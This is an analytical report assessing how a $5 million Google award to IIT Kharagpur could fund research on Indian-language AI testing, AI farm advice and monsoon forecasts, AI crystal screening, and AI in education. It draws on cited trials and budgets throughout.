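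The case for local experts is strongest in testing. A company that tests its model only in English, or on machine translations from English, can easily think it has solved a problem when it hasn't. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark in ten African languages, is built from queries by 155 experts. These are probably the queries from the Amplify pilot, since the number and the description match. According to a summary in the Living Library, tests of 13 models showed that English-centred benchmarks overstate how safe models are in other languages.

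Indian groups are doing similar work on a small scale. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) describes how Tattle, a civic technology group, wrote 2,000 Hindi prompts about hate and sex-related crimes to test the safety of language models. It did this through six 90-minute online workshops because it did not trust machine translation. For *UPDESH* (2025), researchers worked with a non-profit to gather 4,399 questions on health, education, money and law that reflect what speakers of 11 Indian languages want to know.

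These examples also weaken the case for Kharagpur a little. Tattle and Karya are not universities, and the partner in *UPDESH* was a non-profit, so the local experts this work needs may not have to be professors. Other institutes also work on AI in Indian languages. Shaastra reports that AI4Bharat, a laboratory at IIT Madras, is building tests around what Indian users ask about, such as how to apply for a licence or a government scheme.

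Kharagpur has a group that has already retrained models on small languages, and its campus is near people who speak Bengali, Odia and Santali. Companies are likely to support Bengali without help and Odia before long, but Santali may take years. Collecting a few thousand questions from Santali-speaking nurses, farmers and teachers, with good answers and recordings of both, would cost a small part of the $5 million. Developers could use them to test any model that is said to support Santali.

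## What can AI research do for farming and materials science?

AI-based advice already reaches tens of millions of Indian farmers, but the government has not assessed whether it leaves them better off. In materials science, models have proposed far more crystals than chemists could make. In both fields, predictions are now easier to make than to test, which suits a university with laboratories on campus and farms nearby.

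### Four uses of AI on farms

The simplest use is recognising crop diseases and pests. A farmer photographs a leaf, and a model trained on labelled photographs identifies the likely problem. India's National Pest Surveillance System works this way. IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026) reports that the system covers 73 crops and 436 pests, and that more than 10,000 extension workers (advisers who visit farms) use it.

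Such models can do much better in tests than on farms. In 2016, Sharada Mohanty, David Hughes and Marcel Salathé trained one using a collection of 54,306 leaf photographs, mostly taken against plain backgrounds. It named the crop and disease correctly for 99 per cent of the photographs they held back from that collection, but for only about 31 per cent of photographs from elsewhere. Newer models cope better with untidy pictures, but it is still worth asking whether the test photographs came from farms that supplied none of the training photographs.

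Satellites help researchers estimate yield, the amount of crop per hectare. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, so researchers use an index called NDVI, which is the near-infrared reflectance minus the red, divided by the sum of the two. A dense crop that reflects 50 per cent of near-infrared light and 8 per cent of red scores 0.72, while bare soil that reflects 30 and 25 per cent scores 0.09. Researchers then train a model on past harvests to estimate the final yield from the index over a season.

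Weather forecasting reaches the most farmers, and the fourth use, advice by phone, is growing quickly. The government's BharatVistaar service answers questions about weather, market prices, pests and soil through an app, a chatbot and a telephone line. By August 2026 it had served over 300,000 farmers and handled more than 7.2 million queries, according to IndiAgri, or roughly 24 per farmer. That is heavy use, but the figures don't measure whether the answers were right. Google is also funding a similar service, with $2 million from Google.org for AgriVaani, an app from the non-profit Wadhwani AI. All such services run into the language problems described above.

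### Farm research at Kharagpur

Chandra, Mitra and colleagues (2019) built models to predict the yield of kharif rice, which farmers sow with the monsoon. Two of the four researchers were computer scientists at IIT Kharagpur, and the other two worked at the government's crop forecasting centre. They covered 42 blocks (subdivisions of a district) in Purulia and Bankura, a dry upland part of West Bengal where farmers depend on rain. For each block, they combined monthly NDVI with weather and other variables from 2006 to 2015. They tried a neural network and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

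Forty-two blocks over ten years give at most 420 harvests to learn from. A drought hits neighbouring blocks together, so for weather the sample is closer to ten independent cases than to 420. A fair test of a model trained on this data would hold back whole years. If it held back random blocks instead, the model could learn how bad a drought was from neighbouring blocks, which is impossible when predicting a future harvest.

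According to KGP Chronicle, the institute also runs a service with the India Meteorological Department that advises farmers directly on crop varieties, sowing times, land preparation and harvest dates, based on the weather forecast and the character of the land. Kharagpur researchers also forecast rice, mustard and potato yields for districts of West Bengal at sowing, during the season and just before harvest. Whatever software this work uses, it gives an AI team at Kharagpur a way to reach farmers that most computer scientists lack.

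### The monsoon forecasts of 2025

A farmer without irrigation has to guess when the monsoon has really begun. Seedlings may die if a dry spell follows the first rain, but waiting too long shortens the growing season. India's weather agency has long forecast when the monsoon will reach Kerala, at the country's southern tip. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that this date has little correlation with the start of the rains in the rest of the country.

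In May and June 2025, the agriculture ministry sent local forecasts by text message. The messages went to 38,845,214 farmers in 13 states, in Hindi, Odia, Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. None were in Santali, although the states included West Bengal, Odisha and Jharkhand.

The forecasts combined two AI weather models with 124 years of Indian rain-gauge readings. One model, Google's NeuralGCM, calculates large-scale air movements with physical equations and uses neural networks for smaller processes such as cloud formation. The other, AIFS from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, learned entirely from past weather.

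Aitken and colleagues defined the start of the monsoon as the first five-day wet spell not followed by a ten-day dry spell within a month. They used rain gauge records to calculate the chance of it starting on each date in each area, then ruled out dates as they passed during the season. Around 18 degrees north, the historical chance that the rains start in the week after 26 June is 9 per cent, but it rises to 42 per cent if they haven't started by then. Farmers whose fields are still dry already have some sense of this.

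A statistical formula then combined this updated history with the two AI models' rainfall predictions to produce a probability for each of the next four weeks, plus one for any later date. The formula could give more weight to the AI models for the coming week and more to the history for the fourth. The history was necessary because no weather model can reliably rule out a dry spell six weeks ahead.

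### How accurate were they?

Aitken and colleagues judged the forecasts partly by the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast probability and what happened, so a lower score is better. If the rains started in that week after 26 June, a forecast of 42 per cent would score 0.58 squared, or 0.34, and a forecast of 9 per cent would score 0.83.

For 2000 to 2024, the blended forecast for one week ahead scored about 25 per cent better than the fixed historical odds, but only about 15 per cent better than the updated odds. The second comparison is fairer because it doesn't credit the forecast with what a farmer could work out by waiting. The advantage shrank as the forecast looked further ahead but was still positive at four weeks.

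Without the blending, AI models are useful over a shorter range. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on recent seasons in central India. Up to 15 days ahead, most predicted the start of the rains about two days more accurately than the historical average did. Beyond that, most were about as accurate as the average or worse.

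The 2025 season was a hard test because the monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks from 29 May. In runs that started on 20 May, both AI models predicted the early rain and the long pause. The blended forecasts scored about 20 per cent better than the fixed odds that year, but one season is a small sample, and the fixed odds were bound to do badly in such an unusual one.

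### Did farmers gain from them?

An accurate forecast helps only if it arrives in time and the farmer understands it, can act on it and earns or saves something by acting, and the test scores don't measure any of these things.

Late forecasts were already a problem. The team divided the country into two-degree squares, each about 200 kilometres across, and 28 of them received forecasts. In seven squares, the rains had begun, by the team's farming definition, before any forecast went out. In five more, a forecast went out one to three days after the rains had started.

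Government call centres then phoned farmers in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar. IANS reports that 31 to 52 per cent said they had adjusted their planting decisions, mostly by changing when they prepared the land and sowed. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because farmers adjust their sowing to the weather every year and the survey had no comparison group. Some may also have answered out of politeness, since the government that called them had also sent the message. Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* credits the programme with helping farmers change their plans, which the survey does not establish.

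The non-profit Precision Development (PxD), which designed the messages, ran a better study in Odisha. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* compared farmers in 57 randomly chosen blocks, who received voice calls as well as texts, with farmers in 61 blocks who received only texts. PxD surveyed 2,058 farmers about their decisions, costs, losses and harvests. The registry lists the study as completed but gives no results. The results will measure only the value of adding a voice call, because both groups received the forecast.

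Michael Kremer, a University of Chicago economist who worked on the forecasts, estimates that they will generate more than $100 for farmers for each dollar spent, according to PxD's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* (2025). A high ratio is plausible because text messages cost so little, but this is a projection by someone involved. Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) discloses that Kremer also sits on PxD's board.

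The best evidence that forecasts change farming comes from an older randomised trial across about 250 villages in the state of Telangana. Fiona Burlig, Amir Jina and colleagues gave some farmers a forecast of the monsoon's start well before planting. Those who learned it would come later than they had expected planted less land, and those who got good news spent more on their crops. IGC's *How can better monsoon forecasts help farmers in India*, a summary from a research centre for economic growth, concludes that accurate long-range forecasts can improve farmers' productivity and well-being. The forecast in the trial came from the Potsdam Institute in Germany, not from the AI models of 2025, so the trial supports the idea behind the programme more than the programme itself.

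Aitken and colleagues argue that one season's yields or profits are not enough to judge whether a forecast helped. Suppose ordinary seed earns a farmer Rs 60,000 in a good season and nothing in a dry one, while drought-tolerant seed earns Rs 40,000 in both. If a forecast puts the chance of a dry season at 30 per cent, ordinary seed still earns more on average (Rs 42,000), but a farmer without savings would sensibly take the safe Rs 40,000. If the rains then come on time, the farmer earns Rs 20,000 less than with ordinary seed, and a survey will count the difference as a loss caused by the forecast.

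They would rather measure whether farmers change their decisions. That is reasonable for one season if farmers understand the message, but a changed decision shows only that farmers expected to gain, not how much. Data from several seasons would include both good and bad years, so income would be well worth measuring.

The programme has grown without such a study. In May 2026, the weather agency launched its own AI system, which predicts the monsoon's arrival block by block up to four weeks ahead, according to Rediff's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026). The system covers 16 states and over 3,000 sub-districts, according to Sharma's *Now, get AI-enabled weather forecast from IMD* (2026). By August the agency's AI-based advisories had reached about 52.8 million farmers, and a minister told parliament that the government had not comprehensively assessed what AI had done for farming.

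### What could a Kharagpur team add for farmers?

Another forecasting service would add little. The government has allotted Rs 502 crore to digital agriculture this year, nearly eleven times Google's whole award, and it already has an AI centre for agriculture at IIT Ropar.

Checking the existing services would be cheaper and more useful. It should not need much computing power, since the software behind the 2025 forecasts can run on a laptop, according to *India’s AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*, a report by the science news site SciDev.Net. A single square in those forecasts covers about 45,000 square kilometres in West Bengal, more than three times the area of the 42 blocks in the rice study. A Kharagpur team could compare the new block-level forecasts with local rain gauge readings to find out whether the extra detail is accurate.

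The team could also run the missing trial. So many farmers now receive forecasts that it would be hard to find a group without them, but the team could randomly choose villages in Purulia and Bankura to receive something extra, such as a phone call explaining the forecast in Santali. Assuming Rs 200 an interview, surveying 2,000 farmers twice a year for three years would cost Rs 24 lakh, about 4 per cent of the Rs 5.8 crore assumed earlier for each field.

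### How a model screens crystals

Materials scientists also have to choose what to test. A crystal is a small arrangement of atoms that repeats in every direction, and there are far too many possible arrangements to try them all. *Robust and Efficient AI Frameworks for Scalable Material Design and Property Prediction*, Kishalay Das's 2026 doctoral thesis from IIT Kharagpur, describes the usual process. Researchers generate or collect about 10,000 candidates, predict their properties, discard those that don't meet the requirements and send the best five to ten to a laboratory.

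Researchers traditionally predict a crystal's properties with density functional theory (DFT), which calculates how its electrons behave. This takes perhaps one to ten hours of processor time per crystal, so 10,000 candidates need up to 100,000 hours. A trained AI model takes less than a hundredth of a second per crystal and can screen the same list in under two minutes. Das puts the typical error of such models at 2 to 10 per cent relative to DFT for important properties. Researchers can then run DFT on the few candidates that pass this screening.

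Many of these models treat a crystal as a network, an approach that *Crystal Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) introduced. Each atom is a point, with lines connecting it to its neighbours. The model repeatedly updates its description of each atom using those of its neighbours, then combines all the descriptions into one for the whole crystal and uses that to predict a property.

### Formation energy and the convex hull

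Stability is usually the first property to consider. Formation energy is the energy of a compound minus the energy of the same atoms as pure elements, divided by the number of atoms. Its unit is the electronvolt (eV) per atom. If element A has an energy of −3.0 eV per atom and element B has −5.0 eV, one atom of each has a total energy of −8.0 eV as pure elements. If the same two atoms have a total energy of −8.8 eV in the compound AB, its formation energy is −0.8 eV divided by two atoms, or −0.40 eV per atom. The minus sign means forming the compound releases energy.

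A compound with a negative formation energy can still be unstable, because its atoms might release even more energy by forming something else. For example, a candidate A₃B might have a formation energy of −0.15 eV per atom. The same four atoms could instead form one unit of AB and leave two atoms of pure A. That mixture has a total energy of −0.80 eV, or −0.20 eV per atom, which is lower. The candidate is therefore 0.05 eV per atom above the convex hull, the line that joins the lowest-energy combinations at every ratio of A to B, and would tend to break down into AB and A.

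If A₃B had a formation energy of −0.25, it would lie below the old line and become part of a new one. A crystal on the hull is stable as far as anyone knows, but researchers may still find a more stable competitor. Das gives the real example of MgNdTl, a compound of magnesium, neodymium and thallium with a formation energy of −0.355 and a hull distance of zero.

The hull is only a guide to which crystals will last and which can be made. Diamond lies slightly above it because graphite has less energy, yet diamonds last. A crystal on the hull, meanwhile, may be impossible to make by any known method.

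### GNoME and its critics

In November 2023, Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, applied this kind of screening on a large scale. Their system, GNoME, generated candidates partly by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network selected the promising ones, the team checked them with DFT, and the results became training data for the next round. The team reported 2.2 million crystals below the previously known hull. About 381,000 were on the new hull, compared with some 48,000 stable crystals known before. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

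Chemists objected mainly to the word "materials". Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined GNoME's published list in 2024 and found few compounds that were new, believable and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. They also argued that a compound becomes a material only when it has a use, and GNoME had predicted only stability. The criticism seems right about the headline number, but it is less damaging to the method, because a long list of stable compounds is still a good place to look for useful ones.

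Also in 2023, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, but Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that it had made no new materials. One recurring problem was that the predictions gave every element its own fixed positions, whereas in many real crystals two metals share the same positions at random. Chemists already knew these disordered versions.

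The same problem arose again in 2025. Microsoft used MatterGen, a model that generates crystals with requested properties, to propose a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen with a target stiffness of 200 gigapascals. A laboratory made it and measured 169 gigapascals, fairly close to the target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the product was a disordered compound known since the 1970s.

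Other tests have gone better. In 2024, Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory narrowed 32 million candidates to 18, then made and tested a battery electrolyte that replaces much of the lithium with sodium. In 2025, a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology generated over 10 million crystals with geometric patterns that can produce unusual magnetism, and its partners made two new compounds, TiPdBi and TiPbSb. Still, these projects yielded only a handful of compounds from millions of predictions. Google DeepMind also seems to recognize the need for more physical testing. In December 2025 it said it would open an automated laboratory in Britain in 2026 to make and test materials.

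### Crystals from Kharagpur

Niloy Ganguly, one of the researchers who retrained Llama on Santali, also works on crystals. In *LLM Meets Diffusion* (2025), Khastagir, Das and colleagues combined a language model with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noisy structures into orderly ones. They fine-tuned the smallest version of Llama 2 on written descriptions of crystals. The language model is good at choosing elements that belong together but poor at placing atoms precisely, so the diffusion model then corrected the atoms' positions and the shape of the crystal's repeating unit.

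The team generated 10,000 crystals with its own system and with each of several rival systems. The table shows the share of crystals that were stable and the share that were also different from one another and from known crystals.

| Method | Stable | Stable, unique and new |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 alone | 12.67% | 4.84% |
| SymmCD, a diffusion model | 9.99% | 6.76% |
| The Kharagpur combination | 16.79% | 9.21% |

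The gain is substantial, since 9.21 per cent of 10,000 is 921 new candidates, but the results are entirely computational. Another neural network, CHGNet, estimated the energies, and its developers found a typical error of about 0.03 eV per atom. A crystal that it puts just below the hull could easily be just above it. The method also gives every atom a fixed position, so the objection about disorder applies here too.

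### What could a Kharagpur team add for materials?

The team could next run DFT on all 921 candidates. At ten processor-hours each, this would take a single 64-core computer about six days. The team could then search the literature for disordered versions of the candidates that pass and ask the institute's metallurgists which ones are worth making.

The money would help most in laboratory work. Das trained one model on the structures of about 800,000 crystals from computed databases, but had only some 1,500 experimentally measured formation energies. Adding even a few measurements reduced the errors that the models had picked up from density functional theory (DFT). More measurements would therefore improve the predictions and also let researchers test them.

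Five doctoral fellows would cost Rs 1.2 crore over five years at the rates in the illustrative budget, excluding chemicals and instrument time. If each tried to make 20 compounds a year, they would make 500 attempts in total, most of which would probably fail. Chemists rarely publish failed attempts, so a public record of all 500, with the recipe and X-ray pattern for each, could be more useful to other laboratories than another million predicted crystals.

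## Will AI training and educational technology help students and teachers learn?

Google's announcement combines two aims. One is to teach people about AI, including school teachers, according to Free Press Journal. The other is to use AI to teach other subjects, such as mathematics, which falls under educational technology, one of the four research fields. Researchers have run dozens of good experiments on AI as a teaching tool, with mixed results. They have tested courses about AI much less, especially courses for school teachers.

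### What experiments have found

In the Education Week article *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, Schwartz (2026) reports on a Stanford University review in which some uses of AI looked more promising than others and almost all came with caveats. The review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), is by Walker, Fesler and colleagues. They keep a collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education, but only 52 met their standard for testing cause and effect.

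Of the 868 papers added since the team's previous review, 201 compared groups to try to isolate the effect of AI, and 32 met the standard. A language model did much of the first screening, so it may have wrongly excluded a few good papers.

Students tended to learn more when AI explained things or guided their practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. In one experiment, 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation. Those with ChatGPT took 3.2 hours on average, compared with 5.8 for the others, but scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

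Students' preferences are a poor guide to how much they learn. In an experiment in England with 344 pupils aged 14 and 15, the pupils preferred using a chatbot to taking notes and thought it more helpful, but those who used only the chatbot understood and remembered less than those who took notes.

Most of the newer studies took place in universities, and the review doesn't describe any of its samples as Indian. It found no good evidence on whether gains last more than about a week.

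Averages over many studies are much more positive, but they are hard to trust. In *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, Barshay (2026) reports on an audit of papers that pool earlier results on AI in education. All 39 were positive, and the audit found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed. The economist David Deming instead read more than 75 individual studies. At the start of the year, the few good ones clearly showed that AI without guardrails harmed learning, but in *The education of an AI skeptic*, Deming (2026) now sees some cause for optimism.

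### The Turkish mathematics trial

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which was published in a scientific journal in 2025. Nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Türkiye practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions and then took an exam without AI. The table shows the trial's design and the results reported in KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, relative to students who practised without AI.

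| Group | Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Textbook and other usual materials | – | – |
| GPT Base | A chatbot much like ChatGPT | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | A chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4. For GPT Tutor, teachers supplied the solution to each problem and notes on common mistakes, and the researchers told the model to give hints without revealing the answer. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, most students with GPT Base just asked for the answer, which was right only 51 per cent of the time.

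Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor gave hints instead of answers and had the correct solutions to work from, so the trial can't show how much of the difference in results came from the hints alone. Current models rarely get school mathematics wrong, which should remove one source of harm, but a more accurate chatbot is probably even more tempting to copy from.

Students who used GPT Tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems as the control group but did no better in the exam. Judging the tutor only by how well students did while using it would therefore have overstated its benefit.

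Later experiments have not settled whether hints are better than answers. Walker and colleagues describe a study of 199 American college students in which those who got the answer and an explanation straight away outscored those who first had to work through hints. In another study, almost 7,000 pupils in 20 American schools practised mathematics on a computer, some with an AI tutor that offered hints and explanations. The tutor slowed pupils down, and those who had it learned no more overall.

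A two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee had a better result. *One Click Away* reports that pupils assigned to use the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations in mathematics over a school year. A gain of 0.07 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd, which is worth having if it costs little. But the pupils also used Khan Academy's ordinary exercises, so the tutor may account for only part of the gain.

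### Trials in Indian schools

India has good evidence on an older kind of teaching software. In a study published in 2019, Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian tested Mindspark, a program that chooses each exercise based on how a pupil did on earlier ones. They recruited 619 pupils in Delhi and gave about half of them, chosen by lottery, free places at after-school Mindspark centres. After four and a half months, the lottery winners scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than the other pupils in mathematics and 0.23 higher in Hindi. The mathematics gain would move an average pupil to about the 64th percentile.

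Many of these pupils were years behind the syllabus, so ordinary lessons were too hard for them. Mindspark started from what they could already do. But each visit also included 45 minutes of small-group teaching, and pupils who lost the lottery got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional time.

Unlike a generative AI tutor, Mindspark couldn't hold a conversation or explain an unfamiliar question. The most relevant trial of a generative AI tutor took place in Sierra Leone, where Google and the organisation Fab AI tested Gemini Guided Learning, a version of Google's chatbot that asks guiding questions. For eight weeks, some of the 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8 had ordinary mathematics lessons, while the others used Gemini in pairs in half of their lessons. Walker and colleagues report that the Gemini group finished 0.258 standard deviations ahead, and that the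 gain was larger among pupils who were already good at mathematics. Google helped run this trial of its own product, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

A larger trial of the same tool, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Roman Munoz and Valdes Aspillaga, 2026), is under way in India. It is meant to cover 9,000 pupils aged 10 to 14 in 240 classrooms at 16 schools. In 112 classrooms, pupils were to use Gemini for one physics and one chemistry lesson a week, about a third of their science teaching, for 13 weeks, or about 15 hours in all. The lessons were due to finish in September 2026 and the trial ends in February 2027, so there are no results yet.

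Fab AI staff are among the investigators here too, but the design is fairly strong. The same teachers take both kinds of class, so a few gifted teachers can't skew the comparison. However, a teacher might learn a good explanation from Gemini and use it in the other class, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. The trial can reliably detect a gain of 0.144 standard deviations, so it would easily detect an effect the size of Sierra Leone's but could miss one as small as Khanmigo's.

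The other recent Indian trial didn't need a device for every pupil. *Teacher-Mediated Generative AI use and Student Learning* (Bhardwaj and Bhutoria, 2026) tested a customised chatbot in government schools in Rajasthan, where teachers used it on the classroom smartboard to revise mathematics and science before the annual exams. The chatbot produced explanations and practice questions at three levels of difficulty. Teachers in the comparison schools revised the same material without it. The trial finished in March 2026, but its registry entry gives no results.

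Those results will be harder to interpret. Seven of the 22 schools chosen to use the chatbot dropped out before the first test, because the government had put their teachers to work on the electoral roll. The researchers also registered the trial only after collecting the data, so they call its hypotheses exploratory. Kharagpur should expect similar dropouts from any programme for government teachers, who have other duties they can't refuse.

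The government's AI centre for education is at IIT Madras, so a narrower question would suit a team at Kharagpur. The Amplify Initiative is already collecting teaching advice suited to local languages and examinations. The team could give some classrooms an AI tutor that uses this advice and others the same tutor without it, then test all the pupils without AI help. If the advice didn't improve results, collecting more of it would be hard to justify on educational grounds.

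### Do courses about AI work?

At least one experiment with university students is encouraging. Walker and colleagues describe 179 students, mostly engineers at an American university, who spent three days studying machine learning and language models. Those who used ChatGPT scored higher on a later test than those who used other materials. The students who gained most were already better at prompting the model and checking its answers. A course might teach those skills, but the experiment doesn't show that teaching them would produce the same gain.

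All 12 studies of educators in the Stanford review test AI tools rather than courses about AI. The closest to a test of a course is a trial with 259 science teachers in England, which gave some of them ChatGPT and a guide to using it. Those given ChatGPT spent 31 per cent less time preparing lessons, a saving of about 25 minutes a week, and the researchers detected no drop in the quality of their plans. The trial did not establish whether pupils learned more.

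Another trial in Türkiye did test the pupils. For one semester, some of the 193 teachers had a chatbot for planning lessons, marking and other work, while the rest carried on as usual. Average exam scores among their 2,816 pupils didn't change, but pupils whose teachers had the chatbot became less motivated and less confident. Scores fell among pupils of the weaker teachers. Teachers mostly used the chatbot to create classroom materials and changed very little of what it produced.

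A good course might prevent that by getting teachers to check and adapt the materials. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* proposes something similar for primary mathematics, including having teachers check a chatbot's mathematics and read pupils' conversations with it to see how they reason. This is sensible, but nobody has yet tried it with a group of teachers and compared them with others.

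Research on teacher training gives some reason for caution. In a large randomised trial published in 2019, Prashant Loyalka and colleagues found that a national training programme in China improved neither teaching nor pupils' results after a year. Teachers found the content too theoretical and the delivery too passive. A course of lectures on how neural networks work could easily fail for the same reasons.

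Attendance at teacher training is much easier to count than improvements in teaching. India already offers teachers online courses through DIKSHA, a government platform for schools. According to the Press Information Bureau, DIKSHA had 22.5 million registered users in June 2026, of whom around 300,000, or a little over 1 per cent, were active on a given day. Neither figure measures whether anyone teaches better after a course.

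### What IIT Kharagpur already runs

The institute's largest educational project is the National Digital Library of India, an online collection of learning materials that it built and operates for the education ministry. The National Digital Library of India (2025) reported 125 million items and 94 million registered users in April 2025. If the money leads to courses for teachers, the library is an obvious place to publish them. Judging by DIKSHA's figures, though, far fewer people may use the library regularly than have registered.

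AI teaching on campus is newer and much smaller. IIT Kharagpur opened a centre for AI in 2018 and turned it into a department in 2024, after starting bachelor's and master's degrees in the subject. The bachelor's degree has 50 places, according to Physics Wallah, an entrance-exam coaching company. The department has more than 40 doctoral students, some on Google fellowships. Students from other departments can take a three-course specialisation in AI. The department's website also lists a machine-learning course in Bengali, which could be a useful starting point for teachers in West Bengal.

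The institute also sells online AI courses to senior professionals. India Education Diary's *India's Senior Tech Workforce Turns to IIT Kharagpur for AI Upskilling* (2026) reports that enrolment tripled from one quarter to the next and that the institute is expanding from four programmes to seven. So it has experience teaching AI off campus, although a senior engineer needs a very different course from a village schoolteacher.

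In March 2026 the institute also announced a school of applied AI, for which the alumnus Jyoti Chatterjee has pledged up to $5 million over five years. Press Trust of India's *IIT Kharagpur launches of school of digital learning, applied AI, machine learning* (2026) describes it as a centre for research and work with industry. It is not meant to be another degree-granting school, which leaves a gap for Google's education money to fill.

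### How could anyone tell whether the training worked?

The institute would first have to decide what each course is for. If teachers are supposed to prepare better lessons with AI, someone has to look at the lessons, and if they are supposed to teach children about AI, the children should take a test on it. A certificate at the end of the course doesn't show whether the lessons improved or the children learned.

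A lottery would provide a fair comparison at little cost. The illustrative budget above could pay for about 1,300 teachers a year, far fewer than West Bengal has, so the institute will have to turn most away anyway. It could invite one teacher from each of several hundred schools and draw lots to decide who takes the course this year and who waits until next year. Observers who don't know which teachers have taken the course could then visit a sample of lessons.

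A course has to change teaching before it can change what pupils learn, so its effect on their results is likely to be small and harder to measure. The Gemini trial has 240 classrooms and can detect a gain as small as 0.144 standard deviations. A similar trial would need about four times as many classrooms, or 960, to detect a gain half that size. Training 960 teachers at the assumed Rs 5,000 each would cost Rs 48 lakh, and testing 20 pupils in each class twice, at an assumed Rs 100 a test, would add about Rs 38 lakh. The total is less than 2 per cent of Google's $5 million.

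The pupils should take the second test without AI, some months after the teachers' course. The institute should also publish its analysis plan before the first test, to make it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards.

The institute could give its own students two tasks at the start and end of a course. In one, students would use an AI model whose answer contains a planted mistake, and in the other they would solve a similar problem on their own. A student who finds more mistakes by the end of the course but can no longer solve the problem has learned to check the AI's work instead of learning the subject.

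## How large is the funding beside other money for AI research in India?

Google's $5 million is large for one of the company's grants to Indian universities, but small compared with the government's AI budget and tiny compared with what technology companies plan to spend on data centres. The table converts rupees at about Rs 92.6 to the dollar, the rate at which the award equals Rs 46.3 crore.

| Date | Giver | Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Multiple of $5 million |
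|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Google | IIT Madras | Responsible AI | $1 million | 0.2 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | IIT Madras | AI in education | $500,000 | 0.1 |
| December 2025 | Google.org | Four AI Centres of Excellence | Health, cities, education, agriculture | $8 million | 1.6 |
| December 2025 | Google | IIT Bombay | Indic language hub | $2 million | 0.4 |
| December 2025 | Google.org | Wadhwani AI | Advice for health workers and farmers | $4.5 million | 0.9 |
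| March 2026 | Jyoti Chatterjee | IIT Kharagpur | School of applied AI | Up to $5 million | Up to 1 |
| November 2026 | Google | IIT Kharagpur | Research, training and tools | $5 million | 1 |
| 2024 and 2025 | Indian government | Four AI Centres of Excellence | Running the centres | Rs 1,490 crore ($161 million) | 32 |
| March 2024 | Indian government | IndiaAI Mission | Computing, models, data and skills | Rs 10,372 crore ($1.12 billion) | 224 |
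| October 2025 | Google | Its own operations in India | Data centres, including the Visakhapatnam AI hub | $15 billion | 3,000 |

### Google's other grants

The grants Google announced in December 2025 total about $15 million. Outlook Business' *Google Steps up India Commitment With $13 Mn for AI Innovation* has a lower total in its headline, apparently because the article leaves out $2 million for a farming app.

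More than half of the money was for the four AI Centres of Excellence, which the Indian government set up at existing institutes:

- TANUH, at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, works on the treatment of non-communicable diseases, a group that includes diabetes and cancer.
- Airawat Research Foundation, at IIT Kanpur, studies how AI can improve the running of cities.
- The centre for education, at IIT Madras, develops tools for teaching and learning.
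- ANNAM.AI, at IIT Ropar, develops tools for agriculture and farmers' welfare.

Google disclosed only the total for the four centres, which averages $2 million each. Kharagpur's $5 million is 2.5 times that average, but it has to cover four fields, plus training and tools, while each centre has one field. The $625,000 per field assumed earlier is less than a third of the average centre's grant.

The $2 million for IIT Bombay is a "founding contribution" to a hub for research on Indic languages, so Google may expect others to add to it. The hub commemorates Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a pioneer of language technology in India who was a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. Wadhwani AI is getting $2.5 million to test HealthVaani, an assistant for community health workers, in addition to the $2 million for its farming app.

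Three of Kharagpur's four fields therefore already had a Google-funded project at another organisation. The December package included nothing for the fourth, materials science.

Google earlier gave $1 million to CeRAI, a centre at IIT Madras that studies responsible AI. The source is a notice on the centre's own website, *Google grants $1 million to IIT-Madras AI research centre*.

Google's fellowships are harder to compare because the company describes them in years of work instead of dollars. It says it supported nearly 1,000 years of PhD-level research at more than 25 Indian institutions over five years. At Rs 4.8 lakh a year, the rate for doctoral fellows in the illustrative budget above, that would cost about Rs 48 crore, slightly more than Kharagpur alone is getting. Google's fellowships may well pay more than this rate, which would make the total higher.

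### A graduate's pledge of the same size

The closest match to Google's award is Jyoti Chatterjee's pledge to the new school of applied AI. According to Press Trust of India, Chatterjee, who graduated from Kharagpur in 1977, committed $1 million on signing the agreement, to be followed by "annual gap funding" up to a total of $5 million. Gap funding usually covers what a project can't raise elsewhere, so the school could receive less than $5 million from Chatterjee if it attracts enough other money.

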